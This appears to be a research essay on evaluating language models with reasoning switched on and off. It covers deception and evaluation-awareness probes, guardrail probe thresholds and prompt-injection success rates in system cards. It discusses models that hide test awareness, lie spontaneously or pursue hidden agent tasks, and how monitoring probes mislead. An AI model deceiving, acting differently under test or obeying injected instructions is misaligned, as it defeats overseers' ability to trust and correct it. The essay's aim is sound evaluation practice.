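averaged over the traces. It is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the trace, it was below 0.2 for every model. An average of 0.2 could mean, for example, that a fifth of the cuts led to an even split and the rest to full agreement.

The researchers conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. I think the measure supports a slightly weaker claim if the model had to answer as soon as its reasoning was cut off, as it did in their separate test of thinking budgets. Eight matching answers at 20% show that the model answers consistently at that point, but a model that always refuses at 20% could still always comply at 100%. In the budget test, most models tended to comply more as the budget grew, so for some prompts the answer depends on where the reasoning is cut off.

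They also compared reasoning on with reasoning off, using the majority label from 32 answers per prompt in each mode. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same label in both modes. With reasoning on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with harmful and harmless prompts alike, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more. No model got consistently better at both refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones.

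Some traces appear to weigh both sides. Three language models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. The researchers sampled 100 final answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters came when the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the text.

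### Why early prediction doesn't make reasoning idle

A probe can predict a refusal before the model has written the reasoning that the refusal depends on. Similarly, a teacher may correctly predict which students will pass an exam before any of them have revised, even though some pass only because they revise. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that an early signal is not a fault in itself, since some requests are easy to judge.

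The paper's own results show that the trace can change whether a model refuses. Starting Olmo's trace with the words "Let's think about safety first" lowered its compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. The activations on the prompt were the same with and without those words, so a probe on the prompt could not have predicted the difference.

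A tester could also score a probe on the first thinking token using only the prompts whose label changes between modes. If a model complies with reasoning off and refuses with it on, turning reasoning on made the difference, so a probe that correctly predicts the refusal has predicted the effect of the reasoning. The probe's overall AUROC, by contrast, comes mostly from prompts where both modes give the same result.

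Prompts whose label changes between modes also limit how accurate one probe can be. Qwen3's activations on the question are identical in both modes, so a probe that reads them makes the same prediction in both. For these prompts, that prediction must be wrong in one mode. If 20% of labels change, no such probe can average more than 90% accuracy across the two modes.

### Evaluation awareness depends on the position too

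In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect that a model recognises a test when its reasoning trace doesn't mention it. This is hard to check in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which prompts it recognised as tests. To get a label for each prompt, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning.

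They built ten probes on the original model and applied them to the trained one at 11 positions. The best result came just before the model began to reason, where one probe had a median AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.661 across four benchmarks. That probe came from traces in which the original model had said it was being tested. The table compares it with a probe built from prompts that stated outright whether the model was in a test:

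| Benchmark | Trace-based probe, before reasoning | Trace-based probe, start of reasoning | Prompt-based probe, before reasoning | Prompt-based probe, start of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.640 | 0.477 | 0.566 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.427 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.483 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.578 | 0.443 | 0.448 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.609 | 0.485 | 0.466 |

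On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the prompt-based probe fell from 0.931 just before the reasoning to 0.427 at its start. A tester who turns reasoning on or off but keeps applying the probe at "the last token before the model writes" could cause a similar change without noticing.

The BBH scores also have a simpler explanation than awareness. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the trace-based probe's median is 0.53 before the reasoning and 0.58 at its start, so the start of the reasoning now scores higher, the reverse of the order with BBH included. I would not conclude much from the remaining three benchmarks about which position is better.

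Further into the trace, the scores fell to about chance on WildChat and Triggers and ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 on EvalAwareBench, though some BBH scores stayed high. Two other methods of reading activations also worked best just before the reasoning, with medians of 0.717 and 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues consider none of the methods reliable.

The probes may have done badly partly because the researchers built them before training changed the model. The section sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions, and slightly less often on prompts where the original model had questioned the user's intent. All these readings come from a model that was reasoning, so they show the effect of position but not of turning reasoning on or off.

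### When the label gives away the format

A probe can also score well by detecting how the tester collected the data. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their "reasoning modes" are deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation), and they ran Qwen3-14B with its thinking switched off throughout. They took 250 problems of each type, using a different dataset for each. A probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy.

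A probe trained to identify the dataset also reached 100%. Removing the information that a linear model could predict from the dataset, number of answer options and response length lowered accuracy to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned only the format. However, each type of reasoning came from just one dataset, so removing the dataset also removed the label. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types differently. No analysis of the same data could distinguish between these two explanations.

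Tests of the reasoning switch can have the same problem. Suppose a model lies more often with reasoning on, so a tester collects most of the lies in that mode and most of the honest answers with reasoning off. A probe can then score well by detecting whether the reasoning trace is empty. Each mode needs both honest and deceptive examples, preferably in equal numbers and from the same datasets.

### A shift that AUROC does not show

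A probe's scores can all rise without changing its AUROC. An invented example shows how many false alarms this can cause. With reasoning off, honest answers score −1 on average and deceptive ones score +1. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags any answer above 0. Turning reasoning on adds 2 to every score.

| Condition | Threshold | AUROC | Honest answers flagged | Deceptive answers flagged |
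|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |
| Reasoning on, same threshold | 0 | 0.92 | 84% | 99.9% |
| Reasoning on, new threshold | 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |

False alarms rise from 16% to 84% because the average honest answer now scores +1, well above the old threshold. Someone who looked only at the share of flagged answers might conclude that reasoning had made the model far more deceptive.

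Moving the threshold to 2 solves the problem, and the tester needs only honest answers from the new mode to find that threshold. Moving the threshold would not help if reasoning also weakened the signal. If honest answers averaged +1 and deceptive ones +1.5, the AUROC would be 0.64, and a threshold of 2 would still flag 16% of the honest answers but only 31% of the deceptive ones.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a shift of this kind caused by model updates rather than by turning reasoning on or off. They set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model while keeping the probes fixed. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons.

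In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But this depended on the stored prompts being harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. Similarly, if a few undetected lies were among the "honest" answers used to set a deception probe's threshold, a strict limit on false alarms could cause the probe to miss many lies.

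### Deception probes across modes

Researchers seem to have published very few tests, if any, of whether a deception or truth probe trained in one reasoning mode works in the other, even though many of the models that people want to monitor now reason by default.

The closest evidence comes from probes trained on data with little reasoning. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained falsehood-detecting probes on 163,016 transcripts, only 5.5% of which contained reasoning. They then used the probes to monitor agents that reasoned before each action. Some of these agents had instructions to pursue a hidden task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of scenarios.

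Their method avoids much of the difference between modes. After each action, they insert a follow-up question, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. They then prefill an empty reasoning trace followed by "Yes" or "No". The score is the difference between the probe's readings for the two answers, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out. In the invented example, the extra 2 points would disappear.

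The templates for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 removed the agent's earlier reasoning before the probe read the activations, while Kimi K3's template kept it. For the first two models, the high scores show that a probe can work on an agent that has reasoned, but not that it can work with the reasoning still in context. *Did you lie?* also reads the activations at the yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question, which gives the tester a comparable token with reasoning on or off.

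Other work suggests that a tester should check whether probes transfer in both directions. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98% on the instructed ones, while the best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89% on the spontaneous ones. The gap was larger when probes had to distinguish invented facts from omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous cases identified every instructed fabrication, but those trained on instructed cases identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

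Transfer can also vary between datasets that use the same mode. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested probes for sycophancy on small Llama models in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* and found that the datasets fell into two groups, with probes transferring well within each group and poorly between them. If a tester changes the dataset along with the reasoning mode, a probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the mode caused it.

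When researchers cannot repeat an internal analysis with reasoning both on and off, they can partly compensate by checking whether the behaviour occurs in both modes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used activations from before any reasoning to study why models trust sources with implausible numbers. All four hybrid models tested showed this behaviour with reasoning on and off, which makes the analysis of those activations more relevant to both modes. But it does not show that a probe trained in one mode would work in the other.

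### The four-cell test

The direct way to find out is to train one probe in each mode and test both probes in both modes. That gives four results, and the pattern helps to locate the problem. The AUROCs below are invented:

| Train off, test off | Train on, test on | Train off, test on | Train on, test off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | One probe can rank answers in both modes, but the threshold may still shift |
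| 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.62 | Both modes contain a signal, but each probe relies on features of its own mode |
| 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.91 | Only the probe trained with reasoning on transfers well |
| 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | With reasoning on, the signal is weak or lies at another position |

The tester first runs the same questions in both modes and labels each answer separately, because the model may lie in one mode and tell the truth in the other. All versions of a question should go together into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe may score well on a test question because it was trained on another version of it, which would make transfer look better than it is. Goel and colleagues checked for this leak by holding out whole problems, and their AUROCs changed by at most 0.003.

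The next step is to choose tokens that play the same role in both modes. The first token of the answer is a better match than the first token the model writes. The yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question is better still, as long as the tester records whether the template keeps the earlier trace. On Qwen3, the last token of the question is useful for checking the software, because its activations should be the same in both modes, apart from rounding. If they differ by more than that, something else in the input has changed.

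The tester then applies each probe in the other mode twice, once with its original threshold and once with a threshold reset on honest answers from the new mode. The first result shows what would happen if someone turned reasoning on without adjusting the monitor, and the second shows whether recalibration is enough. The reset needs answers that are not used in the final test, and many of them if the false-alarm limit is strict. With 100 honest answers, a 1% false-alarm threshold depends on only one or two of them.

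Text-only controls test whether the probe provides information beyond the text itself. One classifier should use only the prompt, and another should use everything the model wrote before the probed token. With reasoning on, that text includes the trace, which may include a plan to lie. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may still take less compute to run, but the probe's score is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

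A template control separates the effect of a trace's presence from the effect of its content. The tester saves the model's honest answers and replays the same words after three different traces. In the invented example, the average scores might be:

| Trace before the saved answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Empty | −1.0 |
| Neutral text of the usual length | +0.8 |
| The model's own trace | +1.0 |

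Neutral text accounts for 1.8 of the 2 points, so most of the shift comes from the presence of a long trace rather than its content. The neutral text should be as long as the real trace. In a related test, *Entertain, then Cancel* used inserted and neutral sentences of 26 tokens each, and separately reported an earlier run with a 16-token neutral sentence.

Finally, the tester repeats the test in each mode to see how many of the probe's verdicts change by chance. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes across server configurations with small rounding differences. At most 0.15% of verdicts changed when the model wrote the same text, compared with 12.9% when the rounding differences led it to write different text.

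Repeat runs may disagree more often with reasoning on, because a long trace gives them more chances to diverge. Deceptive answers may need extra repeats, since in Yuan and colleagues' tests they flipped more often than honest ones under activation noise. As with the model's own answers, the tester should count how many of the probe's individual verdicts changed instead of comparing overall accuracy.

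## Deciding whether a result carries over to another mode

Readers can easily take a result from one reasoning mode as a fact about the model. Whether they are right depends partly on what the evaluator claims, because four kinds of result can carry over separately:

| Claim | It carries over if |
|---|---|
| Average score | The averages in the two modes differ by less than a stated margin |
| Answers to individual items | Hardly more answers change between modes than between two runs in the same mode |
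| Ranking of models | The same model leads in both modes, by more than chance |
| Effect of an experimental condition | Changing the condition moves the score by about the same amount in both modes |

In an invented example, a model gives in to friendly users in 30% of conversations with reasoning off and 10% with it on. When users claim to be experts, it gives in 50% of the time with reasoning off and 30% with it on. The average rate doesn't carry over between modes, because it is 20 points lower with reasoning on. The effect of claimed expertise does carry over, since it raises the rate by 20 points in both modes.

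### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

Suppose a tester runs 50 questions in both modes. With reasoning on, 8 answers go from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 10 points, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.23. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the test was too small to show whether reasoning matters. If the tester reports only "no significant difference", a reader may conclude that it doesn't.

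An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the modes differ by at least some margin δ, and looks for evidence against it. The tester sets δ in advance to the largest difference that would not change any decision. One test then checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, and another checks whether they rule out +δ or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester concludes that the averages are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference, which leaves out 5% at each end, lies entirely between −δ and +δ. If only an increase matters, as with unsafe answers, the test against +δ is enough.

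In a larger invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions in both modes. With reasoning on, 55 answers go from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong:

difference = (55 − 45) / 1,000 = 1 point

standard error = √(100 − 10²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.0 point

90% interval = 1 ± 1.645 × 1.0 = −0.6 to 2.6 points

The averages are equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, the tester has to choose it before seeing the data.

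But 10% of the answers changed. Repeat runs in each mode would show how much of that is chance, but the changes matter to anyone who uses the individual answers. If a developer collects the questions failed with reasoning off to fix a product that runs with reasoning on, the list will include 55 questions the product got right and miss 45 it got wrong.

Showing that two modes are equivalent within a narrow margin takes many items. If the true averages are identical and 10% of answers flip, a tester needs about 950 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, and about 8,600 items for equivalence within 1 point. With 20,000 items and the same proportions as in the example, the 1-point difference would be statistically significant, but the modes would still be equivalent within 3 points, so the difference would be real but too small to matter.

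*Entertain, then Cancel* tests for equivalence with a margin of 3 points. One of its measures is how often a model takes a weaker word to rule out a stronger one, such as "good" to mean "not excellent". Only 2 of 42 models met the margin on this measure. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking changed the rate by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 4.0. Even a 90% interval would extend past the margin, to about 3.5, so this small, non-significant change does not show that the two modes are equivalent.

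### A blind spot in both modes

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the effect of a condition mostly carries over to another mode. The model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a figure, such as a company's customer retention, and gives its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented the claim: as a bare number, with a plausible method and valid statistics, or with the same method and impossible statistics. One impossible version reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, but an interval that narrow would require a sample in the millions.

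They measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

If the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%, an estimate of 65.5% scores 0.5. The table shows how much influence the analyst gained by adding a plausible method and valid statistics to a bare number, when no other source agreed:

| Model | Gain, reasoning off | Gain, reasoning on |
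|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

According to the paper, impossible statistics gave the analyst nearly the same influence as valid ones in both modes, within 0.03 for every model. The failure to discount impossible statistics therefore carried over, but the size of the presentation effect sometimes changed. In Qwen3-32B, it more than doubled with reasoning on because the model gave less weight to bare numbers.

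The 0.03 figure may be too strong. Elsewhere, the paper reports that with reasoning on, Sonnet's influence score was 0.64 for impossible statistics and 0.72 for valid ones. These scores also average over three scenarios, and the pattern differs in the retention scenario. With reasoning on, the analyst in that scenario had 66% of the total influence on Sonnet with valid statistics, but only 44% with either impossible statistics or no statistics. Impossible statistics therefore added nothing to the analyst's influence in the scenario where they were easiest to spot. The published breakdown by scenario covers only runs with reasoning on, so it doesn't show whether the same is true with reasoning off.

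### A failure that reasoning nearly removes

A model can also fail often in one mode and almost never in the other. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of comparing two responses on five criteria, and a rule that a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on at least one criterion, the model must say that the rule does not decide. Choosing the response that is ahead on more criteria would then break the rule.

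The researchers ran three hybrid models on every possible combination of results, written in three ways. Within each model, they kept the sampling settings, random seeds and token limit the same in both modes. With reasoning on, the models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments where the criteria conflicted. With reasoning off, the published counts add up to 2,075, or 21%:

| Model | Off, results as words | Off, as signed numbers | Off, as a table | On, all three formats |
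|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 28.3% | 7.8% | 1 in 3,240 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 26.9% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 1 in 3,240 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0% | 0 in 3,240 |

With reasoning on, the models also picked the right winner every time there was one, so they did not achieve this by always declining to choose.

The ranking of the three models did not carry over either. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B was clearly the best, but with reasoning on, the three barely differed. Even with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B did worse than EXAONE when the results were words and better when they were signed numbers.

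The off condition was unusually strict. No response was longer than 17 tokens, so the models couldn't work through the criteria in the visible answer, whereas Qwen3 reasoned in its visible answers on AIME24. The gap between modes might be smaller if the models could explain their verdicts.

The good result with reasoning on also depended on the task. When Pan and colleagues supplied the full responses instead of ready-made results, the model had to assess the responses as well as apply the rule. In this version, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on picked a winner in 84 of 400 judgments where the rule did not allow one. A result that carries over between modes may still not hold on a harder version of the task, so an evaluator needs to test both the other mode and the harder task.

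### When reasoning changes the interpretation

A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. *Entertain, then Cancel* measures how often models draw this conclusion and how often they take "or" to mean "not both". Thinking made 30 of 40 open models read at least one of the two words more literally. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of "not all" readings fell by 28.2 points.

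Neither reading is simply wrong, so a test that counts only one as correct would show this change as a gain or loss of ability. The change also matters in ordinary use. If a user writes that some of the tests failed, a model that reads "some" literally allows that all of them may have failed.

The effect also depends on how long the model reasons. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning early, the "not all" reading changed as follows:

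| Reasoning allowed | Change from reasoning off |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 points |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 points |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 points |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 points |

Short reasoning moved the answers the other way, so a tester who ran only the two extremes would wrongly expect its results to fall between them.

There is also more than one way to turn reasoning off. The drop was 28.2 points with Qwen3's own off setting, and 39.7 points when the researchers closed the trace themselves, immediately after its opening marker. With only a few dozen items, some of this gap may be noise, but it is a good reason to state exactly how a test turned reasoning off.

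The answer format can reverse the apparent effect of thinking. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking raised the rate of non-literal readings of logical words by 19.2 points when the options were "yes" and "no", but lowered it by 9.7 points in a three-way choice. Thinking made the model more inclined to answer "yes" in general, even without the speaker's sentence. The questions also differed slightly, because the three-way version asked whether the conclusion follows rather than what the speaker believes. A tester should repeat the comparison in a second answer format before deciding whether a result carries over.

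### Help, harm and a switch that may not have worked

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested open-weight models on exact operations on text, such as counting characters and recognising palindromes. They report that thinking helped, hurt or made no difference, depending on the model and task. For Qwen3.6-27B on palindromes, the direction depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained:

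| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the published odds ratio and the 6.6-point gap imply that 55 of 800 answers were right only with reasoning off and 2 were right only with it on. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, 55 flips in one direction were nearly cancelled by 45 in the other. Among the 800 answers, almost all the flips went the same way, so neither the average nor the individual answers carried over. In nearly all the extra errors with reasoning on, the model rejected a real palindrome.

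The evidence that thinking made no difference is weaker. Gemma 4 31B had nearly identical scores in both modes on the four easiest tasks, but the log records zero thinking tokens in the runs with thinking on. The switch may not have worked, or the token counter may have failed, since it also recorded zero for GPT-OSS-20B on several tasks even though that model ran only with thinking on. Until someone checks the raw outputs, the matching scores are not evidence that Gemma's results carry over.

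This uncertainty also affects the ranking. With four examples, Qwen3.6 led Gemma on palindromes by 2 points with reasoning off and trailed by almost 5 points with it on. The 2-point lead may be due to chance, and if Gemma never reasoned, only Qwen3.6 was reasoning in the second comparison.

The gap between DeepSeek-R1's scores with and without "thinking" does not measure the benefit of reasoning, although the study uses it as an example of thinking helping. The "non-thinking" run only stopped recording the reasoning separately, and the scoring software could not read 38% of that run's outputs.

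### Choosing which modes to test

These studies don't support a general rule that results carry over or that they don't. Even within one topic the answer can vary, as with honesty, where reasoning had opposite effects in the dilemmas and the game. The choice of modes should therefore follow from the claim:

| What the evaluator wants to claim | What to run |
|---|---|
| How a particular product behaves | The product's own reasoning configuration |
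| How a product with a user-controlled switch behaves | Each available mode, reported separately and weighted by use |
| How the model behaves in general | Reasoning on and off, plus a short or low-effort setting |
| That a result carries over | Both modes on the same items, with a margin chosen in advance |

The deployed configuration is the one to test first because it affects users. If the evaluator has money to test only one mode well, a larger test of the deployed mode is more useful than two small tests that can't establish either a difference or equivalence between modes. Testing a second mode becomes necessary when the claim doesn't specify a configuration, as in "this model follows grading rules". If the results differ between modes, the evaluator should report both. An unweighted average would describe a product only if its users split their requests equally between the modes.

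With adaptive reasoning, the evaluator can group requests by trace length, with one group for no trace at all, and calculate

overall score = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ,

where wₖ is the share of requests in group k and sₖ is the score in that group. In an invented example, a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests when it skips the trace and 10% when it writes one. If it writes a trace for 80% of the requests in a difficult test set, the overall rate is 8.4%. If it does so for only 30% of users' requests, the expected rate in use is 4.4%.

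This adjustment assumes that the requests in each group are similar in the test and in real use, which may not be true. The scores for each group should also come from runs in which the model chose how long to reason, because a run that forces every trace to stop at 500 tokens includes requests that the model would have reasoned about for longer. The safest approach is to sample requests that resemble real use, run them with the adaptive setting on, and report the distribution of trace lengths beside the score.

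### When one mode is unavailable

A claim about products built on Claude Fable 5.2 does not need a reasoning-off condition, because customers can't turn reasoning off either. A claim about the model in general would need one, so without it the evaluator should narrow the claim to the settings that were tested, for example "at low effort and above".

The lowest reasoning setting is a poor substitute for turning reasoning off. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no option to turn thinking off, so *Entertain, then Cancel* uses its minimum budget of 128 tokens as the lower end of the comparison. For Qwen3-8B, using 128 tokens as the lower end instead of off would have made the drop in the "not all" reading look like 65.4 points rather than 28.2. Similar results at low, medium and high effort do not show that the same result would hold with no reasoning.

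If a tester prefills an empty reasoning trace in an open-weight model that has no switch for reasoning, they should label the result separately and report how many answers were invalid. With a forced empty trace, 11% of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's answers were invalid.

Results from a related model can suggest what to expect, but they cannot replace a run in the missing mode. Larni and colleagues found that changing the number of examples in the prompt reversed the effect of reasoning within one model. If the claim depends on the missing mode, the evaluator can send the developer the prompts, scoring code and margin, and ask for a run with internal access.

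## Reporting the reasoning configuration

Several of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, compare how often prompt injections succeed with reasoning on and off. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent that reads it will obey as if the user had asked. The 2026 cards show that reasoning can make these attacks succeed more often or less often. Some of the runs in those cards were wrongly labelled "without thinking" when reasoning was on.

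### Prompt injection in both modes

The table shows selected results, measured without Anthropic's extra defences against prompt injection. The first four rows come from Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, the next three from its July card for Claude Opus 5, and the last three from its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Each figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, except for tool use, where it is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

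| Model | Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Coding | 18.3% | 31.6% | −13.3 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 41.8% | 19.0% | +22.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 17.8% | 20.0% | −2.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Tool use | 21.7% | 14.8% | +6.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.0% | 17.4% | −10.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.1% | 6.2% | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser use | 31.5% | 17.8% | +13.7 |
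| Sonnet 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 19.5% | 40.3% | −20.8 |
| Opus 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 90.9% | 84.9% | +6.0 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.2% | 3.6% | −3.4 |

Reasoning made Sonnet 4.5 harder to attack when it wrote code and easier when it operated a computer. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 faced the same attacker in the same 40 coding scenarios, and reasoning helped one and seems to have hurt the other. If a developer publishes results only with reasoning on or only with it off, readers can't predict the results for the other setting.

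The number of attempts matters too. Sonnet 4.5's 23-point gap in computer use was measured with one attack attempt. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios both with reasoning on and with it off.

Anthropic could not explain the tool-use result for Opus 4.6 because an outside company, Gray Swan, ran the test and did not share the scenarios or the model's responses. The test has only 19 scenarios, so a gap of 6.9 points amounts to little more than one scenario and may be due to chance. Anthropic also says in the card that reasoning had made previous Claude models more robust. That may be true on this benchmark, but the card's tables show the reverse for Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, and for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in a browser.

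### A wrong label

In September, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had found an error in the coding and computer-use tests in earlier system cards. In runs meant to have reasoning off, the test software left out the thinking parameter. This had kept reasoning off in older models, but the API's default changed with the Claude 5 models, and leaving out the parameter now turned on adaptive thinking, which allows reasoning but doesn't require it.

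Sonnet 5 is the easiest model to check, because its figures with reasoning on hardly changed between the two cards:

| Sonnet 5 | Reasoning on | "Without thinking" in July (really adaptive) | Reasoning off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.3% | 0.29% | 0.15% |
| Computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% | 4.86% |

The July coding results were almost identical in the two modes, which might have made readers suspicious. But in the computer-use results, the attack rate nearly tripled "without thinking", which would have reassured readers that the setting worked, even though the model was free to reason in both conditions. Readers could not have found the error from the results, but a count of reasoning tokens would probably have revealed it immediately.

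For Opus 5 in computer use, the correction seems to have reversed the finding. The July card gave 0.54% with reasoning on and 0.39% with it off, while the September card gives 0.18% with it on and 3.57% with it off. But the September tests also differed in that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered requests that a safety classifier blocked.

The card doesn't report how often Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 5 in computer use. If it did so for 10% of requests, as for Fable 5.1, and about 6% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, the substitutions would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the attack success rate, which would leave most of the rise unexplained. However, the roughly 100 successful attacks with reasoning off came from only 4 of the 14 scenarios, compared with 1 with reasoning on, so the evidence that reasoning protects Opus 5 here is weak.

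The July card's browser results compare Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's products, with thinking on and off, but the September card says that thinking cannot be turned off in Cowork. The product may have changed in between, or the July test may have used a control that customers don't have. How to interpret the 14-point gap for Opus 4.8 depends on which explanation is correct.

### Correct labels that leave something out

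Some tables combine results with and without reasoning. Anthropic's test of whether models refuse harmful computer tasks averages the two for Opus and Sonnet models, but uses only runs with reasoning for Mythos models. Sonnet 5 scores 84.68% and Mythos 5.1 scores 85.71%. Sonnet 5's refusal rate with reasoning on could be anywhere from 69.4% to 100% and still give that average, so the table can't show which model refuses more when both reason. Opus 5 does refuse more than Mythos 5.1 when both reason, because its average of 93.75% means that neither of its modes can be below 87.5%.

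In a test of social bias, the same card reports results with thinking off for models that allow it and with thinking on for the rest. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 89.9% of the questions with a stated answer, compared with 82.1% for Opus 5. Part of that 7.8-point lead could come from reasoning. The card states the rule, but the table doesn't mark each row's mode, and people tend to copy tables without the paragraph above them.

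The model named in a row of a results table may not be the one that answered. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published attack success rate for "Fable 5.1, with thinking", 9.26%, therefore almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. The table doesn't give Opus 4.8's reasoning setting.

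Effort levels are often missing as well. The September card gives one for the browser test ("high"), but its coding and computer-use tables specify only "with thinking". In a chart comparing Claude with other companies' models, all of them are listed as using extended thinking, which can cover very different amounts of reasoning, as the moral-judgment study showed. Even a stated level can be wrong. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 in June, changing the effort level of the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high".

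When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models in 2025, OpenAI ran Claude with reasoning on by default and marked the exceptions "no thinking". This convention takes one sentence and a few labels, and would be enough for many tables if they included a token count to confirm the setting.

Research papers vary just as much in what they report. Madur's study of moral judgments lists every model's setting in each mode and its mean number of reasoning tokens. Berg and colleagues' study of reported experience and Szeider's study of reported distress give no reasoning setting. A 2026 audit of agent-benchmark papers gave them an average score of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosure.

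Comparisons between modes will also become rarer in system cards, because customers can't turn reasoning off in the newest Claude models. Anthropic reports that one of these models, Opus 5.5, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. To interpret that comparison, readers need to know which of Opus 5's two modes was the baseline.

### A minimum record

The record below uses the invented honesty test from earlier, in which a model answered 500 questions designed to elicit lies. Any entries not given earlier are also invented.

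| Field | Entry | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Model M, 8B, weights of June 3, 2026. Run locally on November 10, 2026 | The version changed, or another model answered |
| Reasoning parameter | `enable_thinking` set to true or false in every request | A default chose the mode |
| Rendered template | Both prompts saved. They differ only in the empty trace | The template ignored the switch or changed other text |
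| Reasoning tokens | On: median 1,240, middle 90% from 310 to 5,900, no zeros. Off: zero in all 500 calls | "Off" produced traces, or "on" skipped them |
| Visible working | Off: 3 of 100 sampled answers reason before the verdict | The reasoning moved into the answer |
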